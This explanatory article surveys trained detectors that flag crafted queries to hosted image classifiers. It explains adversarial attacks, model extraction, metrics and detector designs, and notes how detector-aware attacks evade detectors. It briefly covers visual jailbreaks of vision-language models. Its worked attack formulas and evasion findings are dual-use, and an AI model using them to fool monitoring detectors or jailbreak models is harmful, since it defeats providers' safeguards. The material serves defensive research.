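# Detecting crafted queries to a hosted image classifier with a second, trained classifier

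## Hosted image classifiers, crafted queries and how a detector is judged

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as bird species or kinds of traffic sign. Most are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights until the outputs match the labels on a collection of example pictures. Many companies that need such a network rent one from a provider, which keeps it on its own servers. The customer sends an image over the internet and receives an answer. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the providers. Customers typically pay by the query, and they see the inputs and outputs but not the weights.

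The target classifier is the hosted network, and anyone with an account can send it images. A crafted query is any image that an attacker makes or chooses in order to do harm. One proposed defence is a detector, a second classifier that labels each incoming image as ordinary or as part of an attack before the provider releases an answer. Research groups have disagreed since 2017 about how much protection a detector gives.

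How much an attacker can do depends partly on what the service returns. The network's last layer produces one raw number per class, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive scores that add up to 1, and the label is the class with the highest score. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, say a service may return all the scores, the top few labels with their scores, or only the winning label. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found that general-purpose prediction services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned precise scores. Withholding the scores raised the number of queries needed to copy a model by up to 100 times but did not prevent copying.

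Two papers from 2019 disagree about whether Google Cloud Vision and Clarifai return scores. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, describe both services as returning scores, and they used those scores to attack Google's service. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, cite both as examples of services that return only a label. Some attacks do not work without scores, so it is worth checking whether a given experiment assumes they are available.

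Atli and colleagues put their detector in front of the target classifier to filter incoming images. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached theirs to one of the target classifier's inner layers, where it uses features the classifier has already computed. Both kinds of detector are trained on examples of attacks and produce a number for each image. If the number is above a threshold, the provider might refuse to answer, ask a person to look at the image, or close the account. Metzen and colleagues point out that customers normally never see this number. An attacker can still learn something from a refusal, so Chen and colleagues suggest that a provider might wait a random number of queries before banning a user.

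### Two reasons to craft a query

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies forcing a wrong label as a violation of integrity and copying the model as a breach of privacy, because copying leaks proprietary information. The first is usually called evasion and the second model extraction.

In an evasion attack, the attacker wants the classifier to mislabel a particular picture. For example, some image services report whether a picture contains violent or adult content, and an attacker may want a violent picture to pass as harmless. The attacker uses an adversarial image, which is an ordinary image altered so slightly that a person would still label it correctly but the target classifier does not.

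In extraction, the attacker sends many queries, records the answers, and trains a copy on the resulting pairs, so no single picture matters. The best-known method against image classifiers is Knockoff nets, which uses ordinary photographs that need not be related to the target classifier's task. Atli and colleagues reproduced it with 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection covering 1,000 everyday categories. Their copy of a classifier that identified bird species reached 70.9% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for the original. Their copy of a classifier that graded eye disease from retina scans reached 53.5%, compared with 71.1% for the original. Guo and colleagues give Google's 2019 price as $1.50 per 1,000 images, so 100,000 queries would cost $150.

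Tramèr and colleagues list several motives for copying a model. The attacker avoids paying for further queries, may recover information about private training data, and gains a private model on which to practise evasion. The last motive links copying to evasion, because an adversarial image built against one network often fools another network trained for the same task, a property called transfer. An attacker can therefore train a stand-in, develop the attack on it, and send only the finished image to the real service. *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud* (Goodman, Hao and colleagues, 2020) reported success rates above 90% with such a method against commercial image services.

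A detector might learn to recognise the alteration in an adversarial image, but a Knockoff query is an unaltered photograph. The only unusual thing about it may be its subject, such as a bus sent to a bird classifier.

### How attackers make adversarial images

The attacker starts from an image x with correct label y and looks for a nearby image x′ that gets a different label. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack seeks a particular one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three common ways to measure the distance between x and x′. L0 is the number of pixels that changed. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation size, ε (epsilon), is the most an attack may change an image, measured by the chosen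 distance. A larger ε makes a wrong label more likely but also makes the change easier for a person to notice.

The oldest attack in regular use is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Let J(x, y) be the cost that training tries to lower, which is large when the network gives the true class y a low score. The gradient of J with respect to the image tells the attacker, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the cost. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction:

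x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

A toy classifier with four pixels is enough to show the effect. Let it compute

s = 0.5x₁ − 0.25x₂ + 0.25x₃ − 0.5x₄ − 46

and answer "cat" when s is positive. For pixel values (120, 64, 200, 90), on the usual scale from 0 to 255, s = 3 and the answer is "cat". The cost of the label "cat" rises as s falls, so the signs of the gradient are (−, +, −, +). With ε = 3 the new image is (117, 67, 197, 93), s drops to −1.5, and the label flips, although no pixel has moved by more than 3 steps out of 255.

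Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain why such attacks work. In a linear classifier, the shift in s equals ε times the average size of the weights times the number of inputs, here 3 × 0.375 × 4 = 4.5. The toy classifier has only 4 inputs, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, so many invisible changes can add up to a large shift in s.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single step with several small ones of size α, recomputing the gradient each time:

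x₀ = x,  xₙ₊₁ = Clip{ xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₙ, y)) }

Clip pushes any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and keeps all values between 0 and 255. They set α = 1 and chose the number of steps by a rule of thumb that comes to about four when ε = 3. Real networks are curved, so the gradient can change along the way. Suppose that in the example the sign for pixel 2 reverses after the second step:

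| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 64 | 200 | 90 |
| One-step attack, ε = 3 | 117 | 67 | 197 | 93 |
| Iterated attack, step 1 | 119 | 65 | 199 | 91 |
| Step 2 | 118 | 66 | 198 | 92 |
| Step 3 | 117 | 65 | 197 | 93 |
| Step 4 | 117 | 64 | 197 | 93 |

At step 4, clipping holds pixels 1, 3 and 4 at their limits, while pixel 2 has returned to its starting value. The one-step attack would have left pixel 2 at 67, a change in the wrong direction. Kurakin and colleagues found that, on 50,000 ImageNet pictures, the one-step attack halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest ε they tried. The iterated attack did more damage for the same ε until ε grew large. Later papers mostly use a variant, projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point within ε of the original. An L2 version steps along the gradient itself instead of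 its signs.

Gradient-sign attacks fix a budget and spend it. The attack of Carlini and Wagner, usually written C&W, instead searches for the smallest change that produces the label the attacker wants. Stated directly, the problem is to minimise the distance between x′ and x on condition that the classifier gives x′ the target label t. The condition is all-or-nothing, and gradient methods handle that badly, so they turned it into a penalty. In the L2 version the attacker minimises

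‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′),  where f(x′) = max( largest other logit − logit of t, −κ )

The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second falls as the logit of t approaches and then passes the largest other logit, and stops falling once t leads by κ. With κ = 0 the image barely gets the new label; a larger κ makes the classifier more confident in the wrong label but requires a larger change. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small the label never changes, and if it is too large the altered image ends up far from the original, so the attack uses binary search to find a good value. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c per image and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each, which makes the attack slow. The changes can be tiny. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made a standard ImageNet classifier go wrong by altering only the lowest-order bit of each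 pixel.

In the toy classifier, the gradient-sign attack changes every pixel by the same amount and needs a change of 2 per pixel to bring s to zero, an L2 distance of 4. The smallest change in L2 distance that brings s to zero is (−2.4, +1.2, −1.2, +2.4), a distance of about 3.8, with larger changes to the pixels that carry more weight. The difference between the two distances is much larger in real networks.

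DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) also looks for a minimal change. It repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and steps to the nearest class boundary until the label flips. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) uses gradients to greedily pick a few influential pixels to change.

All of these need gradients, which a hosted service does not supply. An attacker can compute gradients on a stand-in model and rely on the crafted images transferring to the service, or can use only the service's answers. SimBA (Guo and colleagues) adds or subtracts a small step along a randomly chosen direction, such as a single pixel or a wave pattern, and keeps the step if the true class's score falls. Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) recolours randomly placed squares of the image within the limit ε and keeps each change that reduces the true class's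 lead over the other classes. Both attacks need scores, but others, such as the Boundary Attack, need only labels.

SimBA took a median of 944 queries per ImageNet picture, or 582 with wave patterns, and *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) still calls it a strong baseline. A service under this attack therefore receives hundreds of nearly identical images from one source, almost none of which fool the classifier yet. Query-history monitoring looks for such runs by judging a user's sequence of queries instead of one image at a time. A transferred image may arrive alone, so this method can miss it.

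### What the attacker knows about the detector

A detector may catch every attack in one experiment and none in another because the attackers knew different things. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, set out three levels of attacker knowledge that later work has largely kept.

An unaware attacker builds adversarial images against the target classifier without knowing that a detector exists. A partly informed attacker knows the type of detector and how the provider trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. This attacker can train a similar detector on other data, build images that fool it, and hope they also fool the real one. A fully informed attacker also has the detector's parameters, and can search directly for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. An image built to fool both is a detector-aware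 attack, whether the attacker worked from the real detector or an imitation.

The three levels are ordered by how much the attacker knows. A detector that fails against unaware attackers will also fail against informed ones, and one that withstands fully informed attackers will also withstand partly informed ones. Testing against partly informed attackers is therefore informative only when the detector withstands unaware attackers but fails against fully informed ones.

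These levels describe knowledge of the detector, which is separate from knowledge of the target classifier. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, even the unaware attacker has the target classifier's weights. The common terms "white-box" (full knowledge) and "black-box" (query access only) can hide this distinction, and NIST counts knowledge of the defences as part of the white-box setting. A provider that keeps both networks on its own servers would not expect to face a fully informed attacker unless something had leaked. Researchers test against one anyway because it gives the worst case and because models have proved hard to keep secret.

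### Measuring a detector

Suppose a researcher gives a detector 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 attack images, and sorts them by the score the detector assigns, where a higher score means more suspicion. The counts here are invented:

| Detector's score | Ordinary images | Attack images |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 800 | 40 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 150 | 60 |
| Above 0.9 | 50 | 900 |

If the provider flags everything above 0.9, the detector catches 900 of the 1,000 attack images, a true positive rate of 90%. It also flags 50 of the 1,000 ordinary images, a false positive rate of 5%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are attacks, 900 out of 950, or 94.7%. Accuracy is the share of all images that the detector classifies correctly, (900 + 950) out of 2,000, or 92.5%.

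Moving the threshold changes all four. At 0.5, the true positive rate rises to 96% and the false positive rate to 20%. A true positive rate therefore means very little without its false positive rate, since a detector that flags every query has a true positive rate of 100%.

AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly drawn attack image scores higher than a randomly drawn ordinary one, with ties counting as half. It does not depend on a threshold. An attack image in the top band scores higher than 950 of the 1,000 ordinary images and ties with the other 50, which gives 0.975. The same calculation gives 0.875 for the middle band and 0.4 for the bottom one. Weighted by the share of attack images in each band, the AUC is 0.9 × 0.975 + 0.06 × 0.875 + 0.04 × 0.4, or about 0.95. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1. AUC's weakness is that it averages over all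 thresholds, including ones with far more false alarms than any service would accept.

Accuracy has a different weakness. Experimenters often build test sets that are half attacks and half ordinary images, as Metzen and colleagues did by pairing each picture with an altered version of itself. If p is the share of attacks in the mix, then

accuracy = p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × (1 − false positive rate)

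On a half-and-half set the two kinds of error count equally, so very different detectors can earn the same figure:

| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy, 50% attacks | Accuracy, 1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 0% | 92.5% | 99.85% |
| B | 90% | 5% | 92.5% | 94.95% |
| C | 100% | 15% | 92.5% | 85.15% |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 50% | 99% |

When 1% of queries are attacks, a detector that flags nothing is more accurate than B and C. Precision also depends on the proportion of attacks, and falls steeply when they are rare. The true and false positive rates don't change with that proportion as long as the kinds of image stay the same, so a reader who has both rates can calculate accuracy and precision for any other proportion.

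Published figures therefore need some converting. Atli and colleagues report a true negative rate, which is 1 minus the false positive rate. When Carlini and Wagner retested two early detection schemes on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, catching 70% of attack images meant wrongly flagging 40% of ordinary ones. On a set split evenly between attack and ordinary images, that would be 65% accuracy, well above guessing despite the 40% false positive rate. Chen and colleagues, whose monitor judges sequences of queries, fixed their false positive rate at 0.1% and noted that some earlier work on detection had accepted about 5%.

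A detector's true positive rate can also depend on which images count as attacks. Kurakin and colleagues warn that none of the methods they tested guarantees a wrong label, so the rate over all the images an attack produced can differ from the rate over those that fooled the target classifier. For evasion, a provider needs the second rate.

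## The case for a trained detector: attack images share a pattern that can be learned

Supporters of trained detectors argue that the alterations in adversarial images share a pattern that a second network can learn, even though people cannot see most of them. An attack algorithm computes each alteration by a fixed rule, so the alterations it makes to thousands of pictures have something in common. Neural networks are good at picking up such regularities, even faint ones that stretch across every pixel. The provider also owns the target classifier, so it can run the attacks itself and make as many labelled examples as its budget allows. Three research groups published detectors based on this idea in 2017, and new versions were still appearing in October 2026.

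### The training recipe

The recipe of Metzen and colleagues has four steps, and later detectors mostly follow it with small changes.

1. Train the target classifier on ordinary images in the usual way, then freeze its weights.
2. Run an attack against the frozen classifier on every training image. This gives each picture an attack version and doubles the size of the data set.
3. Label the originals 0 and the attack versions 1.
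4. Train the detector on the labelled images to output p, its estimate of the probability that an image is an attack, by minimising the cross-entropy.

For an image with label z, the cross-entropy is

cost = −z · log p − (1 − z) · log(1 − p)

For an attack image (z = 1), the loss is 0.11 if the detector outputs p = 0.9 and 2.3 if it outputs p = 0.1. For an ordinary image, the two values are swapped. Training adjusts the detector's weights to lower the average loss.

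Freezing the classifier matters because an alteration that fools one version may not fool the next, so a detector trained alongside a changing classifier would learn from outdated attacks. Each training picture appears once under each label, unaltered and altered, so its subject doesn't reveal the label and the detector can reduce its loss only by using the alteration. For testing, Metzen and colleagues shuffled the test pictures together with their attack versions, and the detector judged each image alone, as it would have to in service.

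On CIFAR-10, Metzen and colleagues trained their detector on 45,000 pictures and the attack versions of those pictures, and set aside 5,000 more pictures for choosing the best version of the detector. Making the attack images can take most of the computing time. The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient per picture, while the C&W attack, with its inventors' settings, needs 200,000 steps. Metzen and colleagues used only ten ImageNet classes partly to reduce this computing time.

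### Four designs

The designs differ mainly in the detector's input. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, used the raw image. Their detector is a separate network that sits in front of the target classifier and shares nothing with it. They considered this an advantage over defences that retrain the classifier, because a provider can add the detector to a running service without changing anything else. The provider still needs the target classifier to generate attack images for training the detector.

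In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) added an attack class to the classifier instead of training a second network. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the classifier then has ten digit classes and one attack class. The method departs from the recipe because the classifier cannot stay frozen. They trained an ordinary classifier, made attack images against it, and then trained a new classifier on batches that were two-thirds ordinary images and one-third attacks. The new classifier was less accurate for customers. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, so the error rate rose by at least half. Some of the new errors were ordinary digits classified as attacks, about 0.5% of all ordinary digits.

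Metzen and colleagues tried attaching their detector to several of the target classifier's inner layers. A middle layer worked best against the fast gradient sign method and its iterated version. They suggest this is because the network has already extracted fairly abstract features by that layer but still keeps the full spatial resolution. A later layer worked best against DeepFool, so no single layer is the best choice for a provider that expects several kinds of attack.

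Two newer detectors examine more of the network. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and colleagues, 2026) records which parts of the classifier respond to an image and how those parts connect. For a CIFAR-10 picture, this gives a graph of about 2,300 nodes and 109,000 links, and a second network built for graphs classifies it. *NCCR* (Pu, Song and Wang, 2025) adds random noise to the image, measures how much the outputs of the classifier's neurons change, and passes the changes to a second classifier with only 1,792 weights.

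FeatureLens goes in the opposite direction. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, ignore the target classifier and reduce each image to 51 measurements:

- Nine describe how the picture's energy divides between coarse and fine detail, which they obtain with a Fourier transform.
- Thirty-nine describe changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, including a count of edges in each of 36 directions.
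- Two summarise the density of edges and the strength of texture.
- One measures how far the image lies from a reference set of ordinary images.

A small standard classifier then makes the decision. Yang and colleagues tried a support vector machine, a two-layer neural network and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. These have between 1,000 and 30,000 parameters, while a typical deep detector has about a million. If a customer complains about a refusal, the provider can also look up which measurements led to it, which is hard to do with a deep network.

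Building a basic detector takes little effort. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes an early release of a free Python library that already included two. One takes the image as input, and the other takes the outputs of a single layer of the classifier, which the user picks. The user trains either detector on a mix of ordinary and attack images, and the library also supplies the attacks.

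### Accuracy when the training and test attacks match

The basic test uses new pictures but the same attack family as in training. All the detectors do well on it, though the figures come from quite different experiments:

| Detector | What it reads | Test images | Result when attacks match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Raw image | MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers) | At least 99% of ordinary images and about 100% of attack images correct |
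| Grosse and colleagues | Raw image, through an extra class | MNIST | Flags 99.8–100% of gradient-sign attacks and 83.8% of JSMA attacks |
| Metzen and colleagues | One inner layer | CIFAR-10 | Accuracy above 80% or above 90%, depending on the strength of the attack |
| Metzen and colleagues | One inner layer | Ten ImageNet classes | Accuracy of 85% or more, except for one attack setting at chance |
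| Yang and colleagues | 51 measurements | 3,000 attack and 3,000 ordinary images per attack, including training images | Accuracy of 97.8–99.85% |
| Ben Hmida and colleagues | Activity across the whole classifier | CIFAR-10, 200 attack and 200 ordinary images per attack | Accuracy of 96.75–99% |

The CIFAR-10 figures of Metzen and colleagues may be the most informative in the table, though they look the weakest, because they show detection together with the damage each attack did to the target classifier. That classifier was right on 91.3% of unaltered test pictures. The detector's accuracy was above 80% for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for those that pushed it below 10%. The attacks were also small, and the L∞ versions changed no pixel value by more than 1 to 4 steps out of 255. Gong and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 detector on changes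 of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or nearly 8 steps, which probably accounts for part of their higher score.

The detector failed on ImageNet because training did not find a pattern that was present in the attack images. Metzen and colleagues used the iterated L2 method with a perturbation size of 400, which is about 1 step per pixel value when spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image. A detector trained on this attack did no better than guessing, but one trained on the same attack at size 1,200 reached 78% accuracy on the images at size 400. A provider could run into the same problem without knowing that a better detector was possible.

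In the results from Grosse and colleagues, the JSMA figure deserves more weight than the near-perfect ones. They built their test attacks against the new classifier, which has an extra class for attack images. A gradient-sign attack only pushes an image away from its true class, so it can push the image into the attack class. Their JSMA attacks aimed for a particular wrong digit, which is closer to what a real attacker would want. The classifier labeled 16.2% of those attack images as a wrong digit.

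Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of attack: the fast gradient sign method, PGD, C&W and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of attack images based on ImageNet. XGBoost had the highest accuracy on the first three, at 99.7% or above, and the neural network was slightly ahead on DAmageNet. An older detector that uses the target classifier's internal activity scored between 98.1% and 98.9%. Since using 51 hand-picked measurements and using internal activity both give about 98% accuracy or more, this test provides little evidence about which design is better.

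Ben Hmida and colleagues trained on 800 ordinary and 800 attack images for each of six attacks. Three of these attacks need the target classifier's gradients, and the other three, including Square Attack, work without them. The true positive rate was between 89% and 99% at a false positive rate of 1%, a measure few of the other papers report. Two features of the experiment make this result look better than it should. The test set had only 200 ordinary images, so 1% is two images and the threshold is very uncertain. The perturbations were also as large as 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 76 steps out of 255, which a person would easily notice. Ben Hmida and colleagues describe this as a deliberate stress test, so a provider can't assume the same accuracy for the changes of 1 to 4 steps that Metzen and colleagues used.

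NeuroTrace is also slow. It reports taking between 16 and 21 seconds to build the graph for one CIFAR-10 picture, although elsewhere it gives 15 to 25 milliseconds for pictures processed in batches. The paper recommends the method for offline investigation for now. Pu and colleagues' detector is much lighter and nearly as accurate. When the training and test attacks matched, its AUC on ImageNet was 0.98 for both the fast gradient sign method and PGD, and 0.96 for JSMA.

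Researchers have also applied this approach to vision-language models, which relate images to text and can classify pictures without training for a particular set of classes. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) compare each image with a fixed collection of general text descriptions and train a small network on the pattern of similarities, keeping the large model frozen as in the original method. They report strong detection when the detector has been trained on the same attack.

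### Why a detector can find what a person cannot see

Attack images can be detected partly because small changes add up. The previous section showed how many such changes can produce a large shift in a classifier's output, and a detector can add them up too. Suppose an attack moves each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image by 1 step, some up and some down, and a detector can predict each value from its neighbours with random errors of about 10 steps. At any one pixel, a change of 1 step is too small to distinguish from the detector's errors.

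Suppose the detector is given the direction in which the attack would move each value. It can multiply each prediction error by +1 or −1 to match that direction and add up the results. For an ordinary image, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically within about 10 × √3,072 ≈ 554 of zero. An attack adds 1 to the total for every value, which shifts it by 3,072. That is more than five times the usual spread, so the totals for the two kinds of image hardly overlap.

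A real detector doesn't know the directions in advance and has to guess them from the image. How well it can guess makes an enormous difference:

| Directions guessed correctly | Shift in the total | Shift divided by spread | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 614 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| 75% | 1,536 | 2.8 | 0.975 |
| 100% | 3,072 | 5.5 | Nearly 1 |

This detector is much simplified, but it shows that defenders need the attack's choices to be somewhat predictable. A modest amount is enough because there are so many pixels.

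Metzen and colleagues offer a geometric reason to expect such predictability, based on an idea that Tanay and Griffin proposed in 2016. Only a tiny fraction of the possible ways to fill a grid with pixel values look like photographs, and these can be pictured as a thin sheet in a space with thousands of dimensions. Training places the boundaries between classes so that they separate the pictures on the sheet. A boundary may also run close to the sheet and almost parallel to it, and training doesn't prevent this because none of the training pictures lie in the gap. An attack then needs only a short step off the sheet to cross the boundary.

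On this account, the detector only has to recognise images that have left the sheet of natural images towards a nearby class boundary, rather than every kind of slightly unnatural image. It can learn those directions from the attack images in its training data.

The account depends on attacks altering images in consistent directions. In 2016 there was some reason to think they might, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found single fixed alterations that fool a classifier on a large share of pictures. But they had also found many such alterations with little in common, so an attack could in principle use them irregularly and leave no pattern for a detector to learn. Metzen and colleagues concluded from their detection results that the attacks they tested do not behave like this. That inference is reasonable but covers only those attacks, and they suggested that adding randomness to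 an attack might make it harder to detect.

Grosse and colleagues argue that attack images can be detected statistically. A classifier does well on images from the same distribution as its training data. Attack images are made to be misclassified, so they must come from a different distribution, and a good enough statistical test should be able to tell the two apart. For most of the attacks they tried on MNIST, sets of 10 to 100 attack images were enough for a confident result. The test missed one attack on decision trees, which changed about one pixel per image, even with 500 images.

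The argument is sound for large sets of images, but a provider has to judge images one at a time. The statistical test cannot do that, which is why Grosse and colleagues added their extra class. Their measurements also show that being different from the training data is a poor sign of an attack. They used maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance that is larger when two sets of images have less in common. Unaltered test digits were 0.105 from the training digits. Gradient-sign attacks raised the distance to 0.281 or 0.603, depending on their size, and JSMA raised it only to 0.14. Blurring the digits, without any attack, raised it to 1.021. A detector that flagged whatever looked statistically unusual would therefore flag blurred digits well before JSMA images. This is a good reason to train on examples of attacks, as the recipe does, instead of only on ordinary images.

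*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) supports the same conclusion in a vision-language model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild another network's internal activity from a small number of active features. It rebuilt the activity about equally well for attack images and ordinary ones, so a general check for abnormality would have missed the attacks. But particular features were active more often or more strongly for attack images. A detector that used 100 attack images to choose 256 of these features, then counted how many were active, performed strongly on new images of the same kind. In a preliminary test, results became stable only with 128 or more features, which fits the idea that the signal is faint and spread over many features.

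Yang and colleagues present two theorems to explain why their measurements separate attacks from ordinary images, but neither proves that they do. The first shows that an image and its altered version are at least as far apart on all 51 measurements as on two of them. This is true of any two images, and it sets no minimum distance. The second constructs a straight boundary between one image and its altered version, but a detector needs a single boundary that works for all images, and only the experiments show that a good one exists. Their analysis of which measurements XGBoost relied on is more useful. The most important were the share of energy in medium-scale detail, how evenly the energy was distributed, and some of the edge directions. When they dropped the 14 least useful measurements, performance fell by about 5%.

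Pu and colleagues rely on a different property, the image's distance from a class boundary. An attack tries to change the image as little as possible, so it tends to stop soon after crossing a boundary. An ordinary image usually lies further from any boundary, so random noise disturbs the classifier's response to it less. Their detector can therefore work without looking for any particular alteration. This also suggests a weakness, since an attacker willing to make a larger change can go well past the boundary. The C&W attack has a setting for this, the margin κ. Pu and colleagues ran all their attacks with default settings, so their results do not show how much going further past the boundary would help an attacker.

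### Why larger perturbations are easier to catch

In the simplified detector above, doubling the size of the change doubles the shift in the total without changing the spread. With 60% of the directions guessed correctly, this raises the AUC from 0.78 to 0.94. A larger change also moves the target classifier's output further, so the attack becomes both more likely to succeed and easier to detect. Metzen and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where larger perturbations generally lowered the target classifier's accuracy and raised the detector's.

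FeatureLens gives a clear example from a different kind of attack. A visual jailbreak is an image that an attacker has altered to make a vision-language model comply with a harmful request. Yang and colleagues used 500 ordinary and 500 altered images at each of four sizes:

| Largest change per pixel value | Detection accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 16 out of 255 | 86.8% | 0.930 |
| 32 out of 255 | 92.4% | 0.958 |
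| 64 out of 255 | 94.8% | 0.970 |
| No limit | 98.2% | 0.987 |

Supporters of detectors can reasonably argue that an attacker who makes a large change will probably get caught, while one who makes a small change may not fool the classifier at all. The provider cares about the share of attack images that both escape detection and fool the classifier. Grosse and colleagues measured this share by making gradient-sign attacks with a perturbation size of 0.1 against a stand-in classifier and sending them to the classifier with the extra class. It flagged 55.7% of them and gave another 42.7% their correct digit, so only 1.6% of the attacks succeeded.

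The argument fails if some changes are large enough to fool the classifier and still too small for the detector. Gong and colleagues found what looks like such a gap. They trained a detector on CIFAR-10 attacks of size 0.03 and then varied the size:

| Perturbation size (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Attack images flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.03 | 99.97% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% |

The detector went from catching almost all attack images to catching almost none. Gong and colleagues saw this throughout their experiments, with accuracy on attack images always close to 100% or close to zero. A perturbation of 0.01 is about 2.5 steps on the 255-step pixel scale, which is within the range Metzen and colleagues used to fool their CIFAR-10 classifier, so the missed images may still be harmful.

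To close this gap, a provider should train its detector on the smallest changes that still fool its classifier. Gong and colleagues' results suggest that a detector copes with attacks larger than those it trained on, and Metzen and colleagues found the same for most of theirs. This advice has a limit, because training can get stuck on very small changes, as the ImageNet failure shows.

### How many patterns there are

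The evidence is mixed on whether a detector trained on one attack will catch others, as it would if every attack left the same pattern. Gong and colleagues found that a detector trained on gradient-sign attacks missed JSMA attacks, and one trained on JSMA attacks missed gradient-sign attacks. Gradient-sign attacks change every pixel slightly, while JSMA changes a few pixels a lot. Grosse and colleagues found that the failure went in one direction only. Their detector trained on JSMA caught 96.6% of gradient-sign attacks of size 0.275, but the one trained on gradient-sign attacks caught only 9.6% of JSMA attacks. Metzen and colleagues also had uneven results across attack families.

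The recent detectors did better. Yang and colleagues trained on one of their four attacks at a time and tested on the others, and XGBoost's accuracy averaged 95.2%. None of the four resembles JSMA, so the test may have been easier than the earlier ones. When the detector was trained on C&W attacks and tested on DAmageNet, its accuracy fell to 89.8%, but its AUC stayed above 0.99. It still ranked nearly all attack images above ordinary ones, but its threshold was wrong for the new attack. A provider with some examples of the new attack could reset the threshold with much less work than training a new detector.

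Ben Hmida and colleagues trained NeuroTrace on the three attacks that need the target classifier's gradients and tested it on the three that do not. Its accuracy was 98.3% on each. When they swapped the training and test attacks, accuracy was between 96.7% and 100%. The first result is encouraging for a hosted service, because the provider can use gradients to make training examples, while attackers cannot obtain them directly. However, the test sets were probably very small. All the reported accuracies are multiples of one sixtieth, as they would be if each test set had 30 ordinary and 30 attack images. With so few images, a single mistake would change the accuracy by 1.7 points.

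If attack images follow several patterns rather than one, defenders can train a detector on a mixture of attacks. Gong and colleagues trained one on gradient-sign and JSMA attacks, and it was more than 99% accurate on both. Ben Hmida and colleagues trained one on all six of their attacks, and it scored at least 99.75% on each. Trained detectors therefore don't require a universal pattern, but the patterns must be few enough for a provider to collect examples of them, and new attacks must resemble old ones most of the time.

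### What the attacker cannot see

A hosted service also helps the defender because the attacker has no copy of the detector. To imitate a well-prepared outsider, Grosse and colleagues trained a stand-in classifier on the same data as the real one, built JSMA attacks against it, and sent these to the real classifier. Only 2.7% were classified as the wrong digit. When the stand-in had an extra attack class, which a partly informed attacker might think to add, the figure was about 6.7%. Both are well below the 16.2% for attacks built directly on the real classifier.

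Gong and colleagues also tested an attacker with access to the detector. They took images that already fooled the target classifier and used the detector's gradients to alter them again so that it would classify them as ordinary. The detector still flagged all of them on all three data sets. The researchers concluded that such a detector is hard to evade.

They also ran the second attack on ordinary images, and the detector flagged between 99% and 100% of them. This suggests a less favorable explanation, that the detector may simply have learned to react to the marks a gradient-sign attack leaves on an image. A second attack of the same type would then only add more of those marks. An attacker who searches for the smallest change that fools both networks would leave different marks, and Carlini and Wagner used such a search to evade all three of the 2017 detectors.

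## The case against: an attacker who targets the detector can remove the pattern

Critics of trained detectors accept that a standard attack leaves a pattern in its images. They argue that the pattern comes from the attack algorithm, and that an attacker who knows about the detector can search for an altered image that lacks the pattern. If so, a high detection rate on standard attacks is weak evidence that the detector will catch an attacker who targets it. The main evidence for the critics' argument is a 2017 study in which Carlini and Wagner retested ten detection schemes from seven papers and evaded all ten.

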